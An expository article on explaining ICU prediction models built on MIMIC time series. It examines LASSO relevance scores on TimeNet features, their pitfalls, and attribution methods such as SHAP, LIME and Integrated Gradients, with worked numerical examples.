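# Explaining prediction models trained on intensive care time series: relevance scores, sparsity and clinician trust

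## Intensive care records, prediction tasks and the purposes of an explanation

A prediction model for intensive care is a computer program that uses the measurements in a patient's record to estimate how likely the patient is to have a given diagnosis, deteriorate or die. Researchers fit these models to the records of thousands of earlier patients. Many are neural networks, which calculate a probability through many steps of arithmetic but don't explain it. Explanation methods try to do so, usually by ranking the measurements by how much each one contributed. Doctors, engineers and regulators want these rankings for different purposes, so a ranking can be useful to one group but not to another.

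### What the record contains

In an intensive care unit (ICU), nurses chart heart rate, blood pressure and breathing rate about once an hour. Laboratory results arrive only when someone has ordered a test, so a patient may have six lactate values on one day and none on the next. Input variables, each a single quantity measured over time, therefore differ in how often they are recorded and when values are missing.

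Much of the research uses records from a single hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2016) released data on 38,597 adults who entered its ICUs between 2001 and 2012 in *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*. An average hospital admission in MIMIC-III has 4,579 charted observations and 380 laboratory results, although half of the ICU stays last 2.1 days or less. Its successor, *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), covers 2008 to 2022, and version 3.1 contains 94,458 ICU stays by 65,366 people. The data were deliberately left uncleaned, so implausible values remain. Because the two databases overlap in time, good performance on both does not prove that a model works on new patients.

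The timing of a measurement often reflects what staff were thinking or doing. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023), an earlier description of the database, plots the stay of a patient admitted after a cardiac arrest. The temperature readings are closely spaced at the start because staff were controlling the patient's temperature as a treatment. *MILM* (2026), a paper on language models for irregular time series, uses the term "informative sampling" for cases where the measurement times themselves carry a signal, as when blood tests become more frequent as an illness worsens.

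Hospitals draw routine blood samples in the early morning, before ward rounds, so a sample at an odd hour often means that someone was worried. According to the review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, the hour at which a clinician orders a test predicts death, in some cases better than the result does. The review also describes a false discovery caused by sampling patterns. Researchers found a daily rhythm in the glucose levels of critically ill patients and attributed it to the body clock, but later work traced at least part of it to more frequent sampling of the sicker patients.

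### From 17 variables to 76 inputs

*Multitask learning and benchmarking with clinical time series data* (Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues, 2019) turned MIMIC-III into a public benchmark, a fixed set of data and tasks for comparing models. It covers 42,276 ICU stays of 33,798 adults and uses 17 input variables. Twelve are numeric: heart rate, respiratory rate, temperature, three blood pressures (systolic, diastolic and mean), oxygen saturation, the fraction of inspired oxygen, glucose, pH, height and weight. Five are categorical: capillary refill rate and four entries from the Glasgow Coma Scale, a bedside score of consciousness based on eye opening, speech and movement. The inputs don't include lactate or creatinine, the standard blood marker of kidney function. An explanation of a model trained on these inputs therefore cannot rank creatinine first for kidney failure, even if a nephrologist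 would expect it to.

A neural network of the kind the benchmark uses needs a value for every variable in every hour. The benchmark's preprint, *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data* (2017), sets out the procedure. If an hour contains several readings, the last one counts. If it contains none, the previous value carries forward, and if there is no previous value, a preset "normal" one steps in, which for glucose is 128. A second input, the missingness mask, is 1 in hours with a real measurement and 0 in all others. For an invented patient, before the final rescaling, the glucose inputs would run like this:

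| Hour | Glucose readings | Value input | Missingness mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 128 | 0 |
| 2 | 212 | 212 | 1 |
| 3 | none | 212 | 0 |
| 4 | 190, then 174 | 174 | 1 |

Each of the 12 numeric variables has one value column, and each categorical variable has a yes-or-no column for every category. This makes 59 value columns, and the 17 masks bring the total to 76. Gupta, Malhotra and colleagues (2019) reused the benchmark in *Transfer Learning for Clinical Time Series Analysis using Deep Neural Networks* and listed the 59 value columns by name. Forty-five of them encode the Glasgow Coma Scale, and some categories appear twice under different spellings, such as "Confused" and "4 Confused". Glucose has only one value column, so a reader who wants to rank it against consciousness first has to add up the scores for the 45 coma scale columns.

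### The four tasks

The benchmark's mortality task is to predict from the first 48 hours of a stay whether the patient died before leaving hospital, which happened in 13.2% of the stays. Decompensation, or rapid decline, has no agreed label in the database, so Harutyunyan and colleagues substituted death within the next 24 hours, predicted at every hour of the stay. They concede that this departs from the core meaning of decompensation and makes the task similar to mortality prediction. The length-of-stay task is to predict, also every hour, how much longer the patient will remain in the ICU, as one of ten ranges from under a day to over two weeks.

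The remaining task is to predict whether a patient has each of 25 phenotypes, which here means diagnoses such as septicaemia, pneumonia or diabetes. The labels come from billing codes, which have no time stamps and so don't show when in the stay a condition began. For that reason, the benchmark model receives the whole stay before it classifies. Gupta and colleagues restrict their training data to the first 48 hours, reasoning that early predictions are the useful ones. Both versions use the hospital's codes as labels, so a model's accuracy in identifying septicaemia is limited by the accuracy of the coding.

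Researchers usually score the yes-or-no tasks by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.85 for septicaemia means that the septic patient scores higher in 85% of such pairs. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can do well on it and still overstate everyone's risk, as the benchmark's logistic regression did for mortality.

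The best network in the 2019 paper averaged 0.776 over the 25 phenotypes, with a wide spread:

| Phenotype | Type | Share of test stays | AUROC (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute cerebrovascular disease | acute | 6.6% | 0.909 |
| Respiratory failure | acute | 17.7% | 0.907 |
| Diabetes with complications | mixed | 9.4% | 0.872 |
| Septicaemia | acute | 13.9% | 0.854 |
| Acute renal failure | acute | 21.2% | 0.806 |
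| Diabetes without complication | chronic | 19.2% | 0.797 |
| Cardiac dysrhythmias | mixed | 32.3% | 0.687 |
| Essential hypertension | chronic | 42.3% | 0.683 |

Essential hypertension is the worst predicted of the 25 diagnoses, even though it is the most common and so gives the model the most examples. Acute conditions averaged 0.796 and chronic ones 0.746, perhaps because an acute illness disturbs the vital signs during the stay, while long-standing high blood pressure may leave little trace when staff are controlling it with drugs. Even an exact explanation of the hypertension predictions describes a model that ranks nearly one in three pairs of patients in the wrong order.

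These numbers are a baseline from 2019, and later work on mortality has examined the sources of accuracy more closely. Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, trained models on 7,762 MIMIC-III patients and tested them on 21,682 later patients of the same Boston hospital. With summaries of how the measurements changed over 48 hours, AUROC was 0.870. Adding the timing and frequency of measurement, the kind of information in a missingness mask, raised it to 0.876. In 204 other hospitals, the same addition brought no clear benefit (0.819 without it and 0.818 with it). Models that Pike trained on the multi-hospital data did benefit from measurement patterns, including when tested on the Boston records, so the patterns can be useful across hospitals. But a model trained at one hospital may rely on habits that other hospitals do not share,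 and a ranking that combines values and masks would hide this.

### One network or 25 classifiers

A developer can predict 25 diagnoses with one model or with 25. The benchmark's neural networks take the first route. They are LSTMs, networks that process the hours in order and update a list of internal numbers, the hidden state, at each step. In the standard version, the final hidden state *h* feeds 25 outputs at once, and the probability of phenotype *i* is

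p_i = σ(w_i · h + b_i),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the weights w_i and the offset b_i belong to phenotype *i*. All 25 diagnoses share everything that comes before.

Harutyunyan and colleagues then went further and trained a multi-task model on all four benchmark tasks together, by minimising a weighted sum of the four errors:

L = λ_d L_d + λ_l L_l + λ_m L_m + λ_p L_p,

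with one term each for decompensation, length of stay, mortality and phenotypes. The extra tasks helped with everything except the phenotypes. The best weights for phenotyping shrank the decompensation and mortality terms to a tenth of the phenotype term, which fits the researchers' guess that 25 diagnoses already give a network enough to share.

The benchmark's logistic regressions are separate classifiers, each with its own weights on 714 summary features. These features are six statistics for every variable over each of seven stretches of the stay, and one of the six is the number of measurements. Gupta and colleagues also fit a separate linear classifier for each phenotype, using features from TimeNet, a network already trained on unrelated time series.

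Accuracy gives little reason to prefer either one shared model or separate models for each task. In Gupta and colleagues' comparison, the four-task LSTM averages 0.766 over the phenotypes and their own 25 classifiers average 0.761, but the classifiers used only 48 hours of data, so the gap does not isolate the effect of sharing. *Dynamic predictions of postoperative complications* provides a cleaner test, comparing one network for nine complications of surgery with nine separate networks. Given all the available data, the two approaches showed no significant difference, and the single network needed less computation. Sharing can also hurt performance. In *Multi-Task Time Series Forecasting Based on Graph Neural Networks*, joint models usually performed better but did relatively poorly on a set of infection tasks drawn from MIMIC-III.

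The difference between separate classifiers and a shared network is larger for explanation. A separate classifier for diabetes has weights fitted only to diabetes, and a developer can turn them directly into a ranking for that task. In a shared network, the developer has to trace one output back through features fitted to all the diagnoses together. Ninety-nine per cent of the benchmark's patients have more than one diagnosis, so those features probably mix the signs of several diseases.

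### Four uses for an explanation

Explanations can be global or local. A global explanation describes the model across all patients. For example, Gupta and colleagues use the weights of a sparse linear model to compute one relevance score per input for each phenotype. A local explanation describes a single prediction, usually through attributions, which are numbers that divide the prediction among the inputs, or among the inputs at each hour.

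An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model uses, and plausible to the extent that it matches what clinicians already believe. The two can conflict. Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024), in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, describe a mortality model trained on MIMIC-III without first selecting the variables. A closer look showed that a priest's visit was a strong predictor of imminent death, which was a faithful account of the model but absurd as medicine.

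The absurdity is useful to a developer looking for faults. If the pattern of religious visits changed, the model would misjudge patients, and the developer can act on that only if the explanation accurately shows how much the model relies on the visits. Debugging therefore requires a faithful explanation, and a method adjusted to look sensible to doctors would have hidden the fault. Global explanations suit the search for a general flaw, while local ones help to work out why a particular patient's score was wrong.

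A clinician at the bedside needs a local explanation that helps them decide whether to believe one patient's score. Such an explanation is judged by its effect on what clinicians do, so trust must be distinguished from reliance. Trust is the clinician's attitude to the model, and reliance is how far the model's output changes the clinician's actions. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. A plausible explanation is easier for a busy reader to take in, but it can also raise trust in a wrong prediction. Abgrall and colleagues warn that explanations may leave clinicians less able to catch a model's major errors.

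Regulators judge a product across all the patients it will be used on, so global explanations matter more to them. They also need stability, meaning that a ranking changes little when developers retrain the model, resample the data or switch to another explanation method. Suppose a manufacturer submits a ranking with blood pressure at the top, and a routine update with the same accuracy puts temperature there. Either the submitted ranking describes a model that is no longer on sale, or it was never reliable.

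The most demanding use of a ranking is as a medical hypothesis, for example that lactate drives the risk of death in some group of patients. This use requires a global explanation that is faithful and stable. Plausibility is not a useful test, because a new finding may well look odd. Even then, the explanation describes only the model, which has learned from records that mix biology with staff decisions. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with four patients. Two have lactate results, 4.2 and 1.1. The other two had no test, and an analyst enters −1 for them. The lactate column now also records exactly whom the doctors chose to test. The benchmark's fill-in values have a similar effect, because a glucose level that stays at exactly 128 hour after hour reveals that nobody has measured it, even without the mask.

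Shahin and colleagues prove that when the decision to test depends on the level of the substance, the data do not determine what the untested patients' levels were, and there is no unique way to divide the predictive information between the value and the order. Better analysis of the same data cannot solve this problem. Under stated assumptions, disagreement between hospitals can refute the idea that a relationship is purely biological, but agreement cannot establish it. The problem does not arise for tests that staff perform on every patient. Heart rate and blood pressure, which nurses chart roughly every hour, come much closer to that condition than lactate does.

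## Relevance scores computed from sparse linear weights

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The weights are a natural way to rank the inputs, since an input with large weights can change the prediction more than an input with small ones. But with hourly data, the benchmark's 76 inputs over 48 hours come to 3,648 numbers per patient, so a linear model would need separate weights for glucose in hour 10 and hour 11. It could not recognise a steady rise that starts at a different hour in each patient. Recurrent networks such as the benchmark's LSTMs can recognise such a rise, but they usually have no set of weights that applies only to glucose.

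Gupta and colleagues, at TCS Research in New Delhi, combined the two kinds of model. A recurrent network summarises the history of each input separately, and a sparse linear model makes the prediction from the summaries. Each weight therefore belongs to one input, so a developer can add up an input's weights to get its relevance score. The group first described the method in a 2018 workshop paper, *Using Features from Pre-trained TimeNet for Clinical Predictions*, and included it with the same results in the longer 2019 paper.

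### How TimeNet summarises a series

The recurrent network is TimeNet, which Malhotra, TV and colleagues (2017) trained as an autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to compress data and rebuild it. The first network, the encoder, reads a series one value at a time and updates its hidden state. The second, the decoder, receives only the final hidden state and the number of steps and has to reproduce the series in reverse order, so the final state has to carry the information needed to rebuild the series. Training reduces the squared difference between the original and reproduced values. After training, the developers drop the decoder and use the encoder's final state as a summary of the series.

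The encoder has three layers of 60 units, so every summary consists of 180 numbers, whatever the length of the series. Each unit updates its value *h* at step *t* by the rule

h_t = (1 − u_t) h_{t−1} + u_t c_t,

where c_t is a proposed new value between −1 and 1, and u_t, between 0 and 1, is the share of the old value to replace. A unit with u_t near 0 holds its value for many hours, while one with u_t near 1 follows the latest reading. Both u_t and c_t depend on the current input and on the other units.

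The training data were 18 public datasets with about 11,000 series in total. They were almost entirely non-medical, though one dataset contains electrocardiograms. The others include Italian electricity demand, sensor readings from a robot dog, lightning, and the outlines of leaves and fish. Malhotra and colleagues then tested the summaries on 30 datasets not used to train TimeNet. On 25 of them, a classifier using the summaries matched or beat a standard method that compares series after stretching them in time.

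Before training, the researchers rescaled every series to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so TimeNet learned mainly from the shapes of the series rather than their absolute levels. Levels are important in medicine. A glucose of 90 all day has the same flat shape as a glucose of 250 all day, but the two differ medically. Rescaling glucose across all patients preserves this difference, while rescaling each patient's series separately would erase it before the data reached TimeNet.

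None of the 180 numbers has a clinical name. *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models* (2025) examines seven simple patterns in newer pre-trained networks, which gives some idea of what a linear classifier can extract from summaries of this kind. Trends and shifts in level were easy to read from the early layers, while the spread of the values and sudden changes were easy to read from the deeper ones. Periodic patterns and stretched or compressed timing were the hardest to read. If TimeNet behaves similarly, a linear classifier can use a fall in blood pressure more easily than a daily cycle.

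### The classifier and its loss function

For each patient, Gupta and colleagues pass the 76 inputs through TimeNet one at a time. This includes the 17 missingness masks and every yes-or-no column of the coma scale. They then join the summaries into a single list of 76 × 180 = 13,680 numbers. Let z_jk be the *k*-th summary number for input *j*, and w_jk its weight. The output of the classifier is

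ŷ = Σ_j Σ_k w_jk z_jk.

This output is a sum of 76 terms, one per input. This structure makes the later ranking possible, but it prevents the model from capturing interactions between inputs. For example, low blood pressure is more alarming when heart rate is high, but the classifier has no term for the combination.

The researchers choose the weights that minimise

(1/N) Σ_i (y_i − ŷ_i)² + α Σ_j Σ_k |w_jk|,

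where N is the number of stays in the training data and y_i is 1 if the patient has the diagnosis and 0 otherwise. The first part is the average squared error. The second is the LASSO penalty, also called the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the absolute weights multiplied by a constant α. A larger α leaves fewer weights in use. Gupta and colleagues tried five values on held-out patients and settled on 0.0001 for the phenotypes and 0.0003 for mortality. Fitting one classifier took about 30 minutes on a four-core computer, including the search for α.

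Because the model is a linear regression on labels of 0 and 1, ŷ can fall below 0 or rise above 1. This does not affect AUROC, but a hospital would have to convert ŷ before displaying it as a probability.

The researchers solve this problem once for each of the 25 phenotypes, keeping TimeNet fixed. Differences between the 25 rankings therefore show nothing about how a jointly trained network divides its features among tasks.

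### Why the penalty produces zeros

A case with a single feature shows why the L1 penalty removes weights completely. Suppose that the feature's average square is 1, and that *b* is the weight that would fit best without a penalty. Apart from a constant, the loss is then

(w − b)² + α|w|.

For positive *w*, the slope of this curve is 2(w − b) + α, which equals zero at w = b − α/2. If *b* is positive but smaller than α/2, the slope is above zero for every positive *w*, so any step away from zero raises the loss and the best weight is exactly 0. The same reasoning applies on the negative side, which gives the general solution

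w = sign(b) × max(|b| − α/2, 0).

Statisticians call this soft-thresholding. Every weight moves towards zero by a fixed amount, and any weight that would cross zero stops at zero. With α = 0.2, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.4 and a weight of 0.08 becomes 0. A penalty on the squared weight, αw², instead gives the solution b/(1 + α), so the two weights become 0.42 and 0.07. The squared penalty has almost no slope near zero, so it does little to push an already small weight to zero.

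The formula extends to many features only if they are unrelated to each other. Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, describe this condition as almost never met in practice. Systolic, diastolic and mean blood pressure, for example, rise and fall together. LASSO tends to keep one of several such similar features, and a small change in the data can change which one. The meaning of a weight also depends on the other inputs, because a weight describes the relation between a feature and the outcome when all the other features stay constant (scikit-learn, *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*). A small weight for diastolic pressure may therefore mean only that the model already includes systolic and mean pressure.

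The units of measurement also affect which features are selected, because a feature with small values needs a larger weight to have the same effect, and LASSO penalizes larger weights more. Larsson and Wallin fitted LASSO to four public datasets after rescaling the features in two common ways. In one dataset, the five features with the largest weights under the first method all had a weight of zero under the second.

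Their analysis of yes-or-no features is relevant to the coma scale columns. If a share *q* of patients have a "yes", the feature's variance is q(1 − q). When features are unscaled and uncorrelated, LASSO shrinks each weight by an amount inversely proportional to the feature's variance. A category that 1% of patients have therefore loses about 25 times as much weight as one that half of them have. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation cuts the ratio to about five. Dividing by the variance instead removes the difference, but makes the estimated weights noisier.

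The TimeNet classifiers do not use the yes-or-no columns directly, so these ratios don't carry over exactly, but the mechanism does. For every patient who never enters a given coma category, TimeNet receives the same row of zeros and returns the same 180 numbers. LASSO can easily drop features that are identical for nearly everyone, even if the category is a grave sign in the few patients who have it.

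### Adding up the weights

The relevance score of input *j* is the sum of its absolute weights:

r_j = |w_j1| + |w_j2| + … + |w_j180|.

Gupta and colleagues then apply min–max rescaling, which stretches the scores for each phenotype to run from 0 to 1:

r′_j = (r_j − r_min) / (r_max − r_min).

The table illustrates the calculation with an invented model that has three inputs and two summary numbers per input. The last column shows how much each input would add to the output for a patient whose summary numbers all equal 0.5.

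| Input | Weights | Relevance score | Rescaled score | Added to this patient's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 0.4, −0.3 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Heart rate | 0.2, −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Systolic pressure | 0.1, 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 |

For this patient, systolic pressure contributes as much as glucose, although its rescaled score is 0. Heart rate has a score of 0.5 but contributes nothing because its two weights cancel out. For a patient with summary numbers of 0.5 and −0.5 for each input, glucose would contribute 0.35, heart rate 0.2 and systolic pressure 0.05, which matches the ranking by score. But if the two heart rate numbers were nearly equal in every patient, heart rate would have almost no effect on the model's predictions, and its score would still be 0.5.

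TimeNet's summary numbers always lie between −1 and 1, so r_j is an upper limit on how far input *j* can raise or lower the output. How close an input comes to this limit depends on how much its summary numbers vary between patients, which the formula ignores. For example, a weight of 0.1 on a number that varies by 0.9 moves the output by 0.09, over ten times as much as the 0.008 from a weight of 0.4 on a number that varies by 0.02.

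The scores also don't show the direction of an effect. Reversing the sign of every weight in the table would reverse the order of the patients by predicted risk but leave all the scores unchanged. Even keeping the signs would not show a clinician whether high glucose raises the predicted risk, because the weights apply to the numbers TimeNet produces, which need not rise with glucose.

Rescaling creates a separate problem because it always sets the lowest score to 0. An input can therefore appear irrelevant while the model is using it, as systolic pressure does here. This does not happen if LASSO has removed all the weights of at least one input, because r_min is then already 0. A reader who sees only the rescaled scores cannot tell whether a 0 means that the model ignores the input. Rescaling also always sets the highest score to 1, so a score of 1 may represent very different amounts of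 weight for different diagnoses.

The same model can provide better summaries with little extra work. Since its output is a sum of 76 terms, a developer can calculate each input's signed term for each patient. These terms explain the classifier's output for that patient exactly. The standard deviation of each input's term across patients gives a global score that accounts for both cancellation and scale. This score still needs careful interpretation for inputs that move together, such as the three blood pressures, because their terms can offset each other.

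### Accuracy and the variables at the top

The TimeNet classifiers are nearly as accurate as a full network. On the phenotypes, they score on average within 0.005 of the benchmark's multi-task LSTM and 0.02 above its logistic regression on hand-made statistics. The LSTM is ahead on about 20 of the 25 phenotypes, usually by 0.01 or 0.02. The largest exception is chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, where the TimeNet classifier scores 0.710 and the LSTM 0.679. For mortality, the TimeNet classifier scores 0.852 and the LSTM 0.863.

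Gupta and colleagues raised the phenotype average to 0.772 by adding a feature that shows whether the patient had the same diagnosis in an earlier hospital stay. Most of the improvement was in long-term conditions, as one would expect. The feature is hard to place in the ranking, though, because it has only one weight, while every other input has 180 weights that contribute to its score.

Results for a much larger general-purpose network are less encouraging. In *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Multimodal Public Electronic Health Records*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) fed the first 24 hours of vital signs from MIMIC-IV into MOMENT, a network pre-trained on 13 million series from many fields. They left MOMENT unchanged and fitted a logistic regression to its output. AUROC for mortality was 0.734, compared with 0.854 for the same regression on plain hourly averages and 0.878 for features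 from a recurrent network trained on the ICU data. The recurrent network also received missingness masks, but the hourly averages did not include them, so the masks can't explain why MOMENT did worse than the averages. Features from non-medical series are evidently not always good enough for clinical prediction, and TimeNet's result may be partly due to having a separate set of 180 numbers for each input.

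In the TimeNet classifiers, glucose has the highest relevance score for diabetes with complications, and systolic blood pressure has the highest for essential hypertension. Gupta and colleagues call both results intuitive and suggest that medical experts could use such rankings as a basic check on a model. The check can expose gross errors. If temperature ranked first for diabetes, for example, a developer would have good reason to look for a mistake in the data.

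A ranking that passes the check is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the explanation is plausible. The researchers do not report how much accuracy the diabetes classifier loses without glucose, which would test its dependence on glucose more directly. The high score also does not show which aspect of glucose the classifier uses. Staff measure glucose more often in patients they know to be diabetic, so a series that moves up and down many times a day reveals close monitoring as well as unstable blood sugar. A low score for the glucose mask would therefore not rule out that the classifier uses how often glucose was measured.

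Another weakness of the hypertension ranking is that its classifier has an AUROC of 0.659, the lowest of the 25, compared with 0.875 for diabetes with complications. Rescaling gives the leading variable a score of 1 in both cases, so readers cannot tell from the rankings alone that one model is much better than the other.

### Few weights, possibly many variables

Gupta and colleagues report that 96.2 ± 0.8% of the weights are approximately zero, which leaves around 550 of the 13,680 for each phenotype. (Exactly 3.8% would be 520, but 550 is within the reported spread.) The percentage is based on summary numbers, while clinicians think in variables, so it can make the model seem to rely on fewer variables than it does.

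A model with 550 nonzero weights could use all 76 inputs or as few as four. Spread evenly over the 76 inputs, the weights come to about seven per input, which leaves about 173 of each input's 180 weights at zero. Four inputs have 720 weights between them, enough to hold all 550. The L1 penalty does not favour the model with fewer inputs, because a weight of 0.1 adds the same amount to the penalty whether it belongs to an input already in use or to a new one. One fix is a group penalty, which can set all 180 weights of an input to zero together.

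Counting weights by clinical variable favours variables with many columns. If the 550 weights were spread evenly across columns, the 45 coma scale columns would hold about 325 of them. A fair comparison with glucose requires adding the coma scale columns' scores together, which would favour consciousness for the same reason.

Models small enough to read in full lose some accuracy. *A flexible symbolic regression method for constructing interpretable clinical prediction models* tests short formulas on the same 25 phenotypes. With at most ten terms, the formulas averaged an AUROC of 0.72 and logistic regression 0.68. Logistic regression needed 100 features to match the ten-term formulas. The TimeNet classifiers have an AUROC about 0.04 higher than those formulas, but nobody can interpret 550 weights on unnamed features without first combining them, so the quality of the relevance formula matters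 a good deal.

### HealthNet

The same 2019 paper contains a second network, HealthNet, which does learn several tasks jointly. *Transfer Learning for Clinical Time Series Analysis using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) introduced it as MIMIC-Net. All 76 inputs enter the network together at every hour and pass through two layers of 300 units. Gupta and colleagues trained it to predict 20 of the 25 phenotypes at once, after removing every patient who had any of the remaining five from the network's training data. They then froze the network and fitted a separate logistic regression on its features for each of those five, again with an L1 penalty. They repeated the procedure with a second random split, for ten held-out phenotypes in all, and also tested the features on mortality.

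The researchers counted a weight as zero if its absolute value was below 0.001. The shares they report translate into these approximate numbers of features in use:

| Features available to the regression | Total | In use for a phenotype, on average | In use for mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made statistics, without HealthNet | 714 | 70 | 59 |
| HealthNet, top layer | 300 | 14 | 64 |
| HealthNet, both layers | 600 | 16 | 80 |

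The mortality regression uses more than four times as many top-layer units as the regression for a typical phenotype. Gupta and colleagues suggest that HealthNet, having learned only from diagnoses, has no compact feature for the risk of death, so the regression has to combine many units. The first row of the table supports this explanation. With hand-made statistics, the mortality regression uses slightly fewer features than a phenotype regression, so the task itself does not seem to require many. The penalty strength may also contribute to the difference, because the researchers chose it separately for each task.

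Across all 11 tasks, the regressions use only 130 of the 300 top-layer units. The ten phenotype regressions use about 14 units each and the mortality regression uses 64, for a total of roughly 200 uses, so each of the 130 units serves about 1.5 tasks on average. This suggests that the tasks share fewer units than the phrase "generic features" might imply. The count is rough because each random split needs its own pre-trained network, and unit 17 in one network presumably does not correspond to unit 17 in the other.

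Each of the 130 HealthNet units mixes many inputs, so the units can't be read as a short list of the clinical variables the model relies on. At every hour, each unit in the first layer combines all 76 inputs with the previous values of the whole layer, and each unit in the second layer combines the results. A single unit might respond to high glucose together with falling blood pressure, or to something with no medical description. A weight of 0.3 on that unit shows that the regression uses it, but not how to divide the 0.3 between glucose and blood pressure. The sum that produced relevance scores for TimeNet can therefore rank HealthNet's units but not the patient's measurements.

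Gupta and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, or continuing to train HealthNet's weights on the new task. With all the training data, this was about as accurate as using the frozen network. With less data, fine-tuning with a penalty was better for phenotypes, and the frozen network was better for mortality. Fine-tuning makes the weights even harder to interpret because the units change from task to task.

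Like HealthNet, more recent ICU models learn from all the variables together. *PULSE-ICU* (2025) describes a network pre-trained on intensive care records. The network was fine-tuned on only 24-hour records but reached an AUROC of 0.880 when predicting mortality from 48 hours of data. To rank the variables in such a network, developers have to trace its output back through every layer to the original measurements.

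## Attribution methods for deep time-series models

Attribution methods are based on how a network's output changes when its inputs change, so they can explain a network even when its weights don't correspond to individual inputs. Some methods only vary the inputs, while others use the network's internal calculations. All of them require an assumption about what the patient's record would look like without a given measurement, and this assumption can affect the result as much as the attribution formula does.

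### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to models under the name SHAP. Suppose a model predicts a 0.1 risk of death for a patient without the lactate or blood pressure values. High lactate adds 0.2, low blood pressure adds 0.1, and the two together add a further 0.3, so the full prediction is 0.7. Neither input produces the last 0.3 alone, so it is hard to decide how to divide it between them.

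The Shapley rule introduces the inputs in every possible order and averages the increases:

| Order | Increase from lactate | Increase from blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate, then blood pressure | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Blood pressure, then lactate | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Each input's contribution is its own effect plus half of the joint effect. The contributions add up to 0.6, which is the rise from 0.1 to 0.7. But the two contributions don't show that there was a joint effect. A model in which lactate always added 0.35 and low blood pressure always added 0.25 would have the same explanation for this patient, but its prediction for a patient with only one of the two signs would be quite different.

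For a set F of M inputs, the contribution of input *i* is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over all subsets S of the other inputs, and v(S) is the model's output given only the inputs in S. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of S come before *i*. Lundberg and Lee show that this is the only way of adding up contributions that has three properties: the contributions add up to the prediction, an absent input receives zero, and an input's contribution does not fall if the model changes so that the input matters at least as much in every combination.

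### KernelSHAP and LIME

The formula requires a prediction for every subset. Treating each of the benchmark's 17 variables as a whole requires 131,072 predictions per patient. If each variable in each of 48 hours counts as a separate input, there are 816 inputs and 2^816 subsets, too many for any computer. One shortcut is to average over a small random sample of orderings. An early version of the SHAP work, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), found that regression was much more accurate than this sampling for non-linear models.

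KernelSHAP is that regression. It runs the model on a sample of subsets and fits a simple additive formula to the outputs,

g(z) = φ_0 + φ_1 z_1 + … + φ_M z_M,

where z_i is 1 if input *i* is present and 0 if it is absent. A subset with *k* inputs present has the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, k) × k × (M − k) ],

where C(M, k) is the number of subsets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the formula has to match the model exactly at both. In the lactate example, this fixes φ_0 at 0.1 and the sum of the two contributions at 0.6. The other two subsets have equal weights, so the regression minimises (φ_lactate − 0.2)² + (φ_pressure − 0.1)² under that constraint. The solution is 0.35 and 0.25, as before.

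LIME, an older method, also fits an additive formula to altered copies of the patient, and *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) places KernelSHAP in a general family of such local fits. LIME minimises

Σ_z π(z) [ f(z) − g(z) ]² + Ω(g),

where f(z) is the model's output for an altered copy, π(z) is larger for copies closer to the real patient, and Ω penalises complicated formulas. The developer chooses π by rule of thumb. Suppose that in the example the intact record has a weight of 1, a record missing one input 0.5, and a record missing both 0.25. Without a penalty, LIME's contributions are 0.40 for lactate and 0.30 for blood pressure. They total 0.70, although the risk rose by only 0.60, and the fitted formula predicts 0.67 for this patient instead of 0.70. Other weights would give other contributions.

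KernelSHAP and LIME are slow because they run the model many times per patient. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that explaining 137,778 mortality predictions on MIMIC-IV data would take 300 hours with KernelSHAP and 64 hours with LIME, even if LIME used only 200 altered copies per patient.

### Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT

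For a neural network, a developer can also calculate the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with a small change in each input. Suppose the predicted risk is 0.1 + 0.2L + 0.1P + 0.3LP, where L is lactate and P is blood pressure, each scaled so that 0 is a normal value and 1 is the patient's value. At the patient's values, the gradient is 0.5 for lactate and 0.4 for blood pressure. These add up to 0.9, more than the actual rise in risk of 0.6, because both include the whole joint effect. Gradients can also be far too small. If a network's output levels off once lactate passes 4, the gradient for lactate is zero in a patient with a lactate of 8, even if lactate caused the alarm.

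Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solve both problems by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline record x′ to the patient's record x. The attribution of input *i* under their method, Integrated Gradients, is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + a(x − x′))/∂x_i da.

As *a* goes from 0 to 1, every input moves from its baseline value to its real value at the same pace. In the example, the gradient for lactate along the line is 0.2 + 0.3*a*, which averages 0.35, and the gradient for blood pressure averages 0.25. The attributions add up to the difference between the prediction for the patient and the prediction for the baseline. In practice, averaging the gradient over 20 to 300 points along the line is enough.

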